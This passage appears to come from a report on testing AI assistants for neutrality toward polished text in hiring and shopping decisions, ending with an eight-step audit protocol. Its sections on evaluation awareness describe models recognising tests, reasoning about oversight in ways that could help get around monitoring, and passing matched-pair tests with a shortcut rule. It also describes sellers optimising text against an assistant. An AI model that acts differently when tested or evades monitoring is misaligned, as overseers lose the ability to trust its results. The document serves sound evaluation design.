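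A seller can therefore practise on one model and use most of what it learns on another, even if the employer or shop keeps its assistant private. The researchers also trained a small model to do the rewriting, which cost less than 1% as much to run as the large one and achieved 39% visibility on the research questions. Website owners can repeat the process whenever an engine's preferences change.

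### Why a passed test can stop being valid

A test measures the assistant on the texts the tester collected, but sellers who adapt will replace those texts with ones they chose because the assistant scores them highly. Even if the assistant is neutral on average, its score for a listing will vary a little with the phrasing, and a seller can keep the phrasing that scores best.

Suppose that rephrasing a listing changes its score in the Bradley–Terry formula at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On average the score doesn't change, so ordinary paraphrases win 50% of comparisons with an equally good rival. A seller who tries 20 phrasings and keeps the one that scores best can expect to gain about 1.87 standard deviations, or 0.37 points, which gives a win rate of σ(0.37), or about 59%.

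| Phrasings the seller tries | Expected gain in score | Approximate share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.37 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 62% |

Three attempts are enough to exceed the 3-point margin. The assistant hasn't changed, and its earlier pass was correct for the texts it was tested on. If every seller made the same effort, their advantages would roughly cancel out, but people who write their own descriptions would lose to all of them.

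A test can include a writer that optimises its text to be chosen. The tester gives a rewriting model a fixed number of attempts, rejects any text that changes the facts, and asks the assistant to choose between the best remaining text and an ordinary description of an equally good option. One version of the rewriter should test its attempts on the assistant itself, and another on a different model. The tester should report the number of attempts, because an assistant that stays neutral when the rewriter has five attempts may not when it has a hundred.

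A passing result on a neutrality test applies only to the model version and instructions tested, because the assistant can also change while the sellers stay the same. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top one, and sales moved substantially between products.

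### Models that recognise a test

Some models notice that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The November model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without writing that it was, and expects test results to become more misleading over time.

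OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside its immediate scenario. It notes that such reasoning isn't harmful in itself, but that a model needs it to get around monitoring. It also warns that the reasoning may stop appearing in readable form as training continues. A tester therefore learns fairly little from searching the assistant's written reasoning for the word "test" and finding nothing.

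Equal-substance pairs are easy to recognise as tests, because two real applicants almost never match fact for fact. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran questioned usually identified a set of identical applications as a test. Such a model could declare a tie whenever the facts match and still reward polish in ordinary work.

This could happen without any attempt to deceive. An assistant that trains on many matched pairs may learn to declare a tie whenever the facts match. That rule gives the right answer on every such pair in the test, but it doesn't help the assistant compare real applications, where the facts always differ a little.

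The tester can avoid revealing the test by putting the two versions in separate requests, so the assistant never sees them together. For example, an assistant chooses a shortlist from ten real applications. One application appears in its plain form in half of the requests and in a polished form in the other half. The difference between that application's two shortlisting rates gives the effect of polish.

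This design needs more data because each request includes only one version of the application. Suppose the application makes the shortlist 40% of the time. To establish that polish changes this rate by less than 3 percentage points, the tester would need about 1,450 requests for each version, even if the two observed rates were identical. Using the same nine rivals for both versions would reduce the number somewhat.

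Evaluators can also run the same comparisons twice, once in this disguised form and once as obvious matched pairs. If the assistant is neutral only when the pairs are obvious, the disguised result is the better guide to its ordinary behaviour.

### Replaying past requests

Employers could adapt OpenAI's method for making safety tests more realistic. *Deployment Simulation* describes how, before releasing a new model, OpenAI takes past conversations and has the model write its own next response in each, while protecting users' privacy. OpenAI then checks how often those responses show an unwanted behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that real contexts avoid most of the cues that reveal a test.

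For behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after GPT-5.4's release, replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases. Deliberately difficult prompts did so in only 54%. OpenAI was measuring misbehaviour in conversations, so these figures don't show how well a replay would predict bias in hiring.

Before switching to a new assistant, an employer could replay last month's screening requests on it, first unchanged and then with one application restyled. This would test the assistant on real instructions, a real mix of jobs and untidy documents. But old requests can't show how applicants will write once they have adapted to the new assistant. Replaying a browsing task is harder, because the pages the old assistant visited may have changed and the new one may open different pages.

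### Auditing live decisions

Auditing the assistant while it works fills part of that gap. For a random sample of real decisions, the employer restyles one of the applications, checks that its facts haven't changed, and has the assistant decide again. The employer uses the second decision only for the audit, so it doesn't affect any applicant. The second request should look like ordinary work to the assistant.

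An audit like this covers whatever applicants are writing now, including texts they have tuned to win. It also tests the current version of the assistant, which a supplier may have updated without the employer noticing. Rewriting the tuned texts in plain prose is especially useful because it shows how many decisions depend on the tuning.

Small audits detect only large problems. If restyling changes 15% of decisions, the 90% interval for the net shift is roughly the observed shift plus or minus 1.645 × √(0.15/n), where n is the number of decisions audited. With 200 decisions a week, the interval is 4.5 points either way, which is too wide to show that the shift is within a 3-point margin but narrow enough to reveal a sudden shift of ten points. After ten weeks, the interval is 1.4 points either way. The employer should alternate between several rewriters, or the audit will measure the assistant's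 reaction to only one.

Restyling the same application is a much more reliable test than comparing the success rates of AI-written and human-written applications. The comparison would be easier, but the employer usually doesn't know who wrote what, and applicants who use AI may be better or worse qualified than the rest.

Live decisions have no known right answer, so checking whether style affects them can't show whether they are correct. To test that, an employer can add some applications with known differences in qualifications, or ask experts to judge a sample of applications reduced to lists of facts. Later job performance is also useful, but the employer sees it only for the people it hires.

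In its update to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A clean audit of warehouse jobs, for instance, doesn't show that the same assistant will be neutral when choosing research papers.

### A minimal protocol

The protocol below combines methods from research on hiring, shopping and model safety. None of the studies it draws on tested the whole sequence.

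1. **Write down the claim.** Before testing, the principal names the task, the form of the decision, the margin for neutrality, a wider limit for any single writer, and the largest acceptable loss of validity. Margins of 3 points for neutrality and 2 for validity are possible starting points.
2. **Build the test after training.** People who did not train the assistant collect texts from at least a dozen new AI writers, made by as many developers as possible, and from several groups of people. They use a new rewriter, new occupations or goods, and some real documents. They record the origin of every text.
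3. **Check the facts.** A program and human reviewers reject any text that adds, loses or changes a relevant fact.
4. **Test neutrality and validity together.** The assistant judges equal pairs, and unequal pairs in which the stronger option is sometimes plain and sometimes polished. It sees each pair in both orders, and again with nothing changed to measure random variation. Some pairs carry labels naming a person or an AI as the author.
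5. **Analyse the results by writer.** The 90% interval for neutrality has to lie inside the margin for each of the seven changes. Requiring every test to pass prevents the developer from reporting only the favourable ones. It also makes large tests necessary: if a neutral assistant has a 90% chance of passing each of seven independent tests, it has only a 48% chance of passing them all.
6. **Let a writer try to win.** A rewriting model gets a fixed number of attempts to improve a description without changing its facts, once with access to the assistant and once with access to a different model.
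7. **Hide the test in ordinary work.** The tester repeats the main comparisons with the two versions in separate, realistic requests, and replays past requests where privacy rules allow. If the assistant is neutral only in obvious tests, it fails.
8. **Keep checking after release.** The principal audits a random sample of live decisions. It repeats the full test when the model or its instructions change, when the assistant takes on a new kind of task, or when the audit finds a shift larger than the margin.
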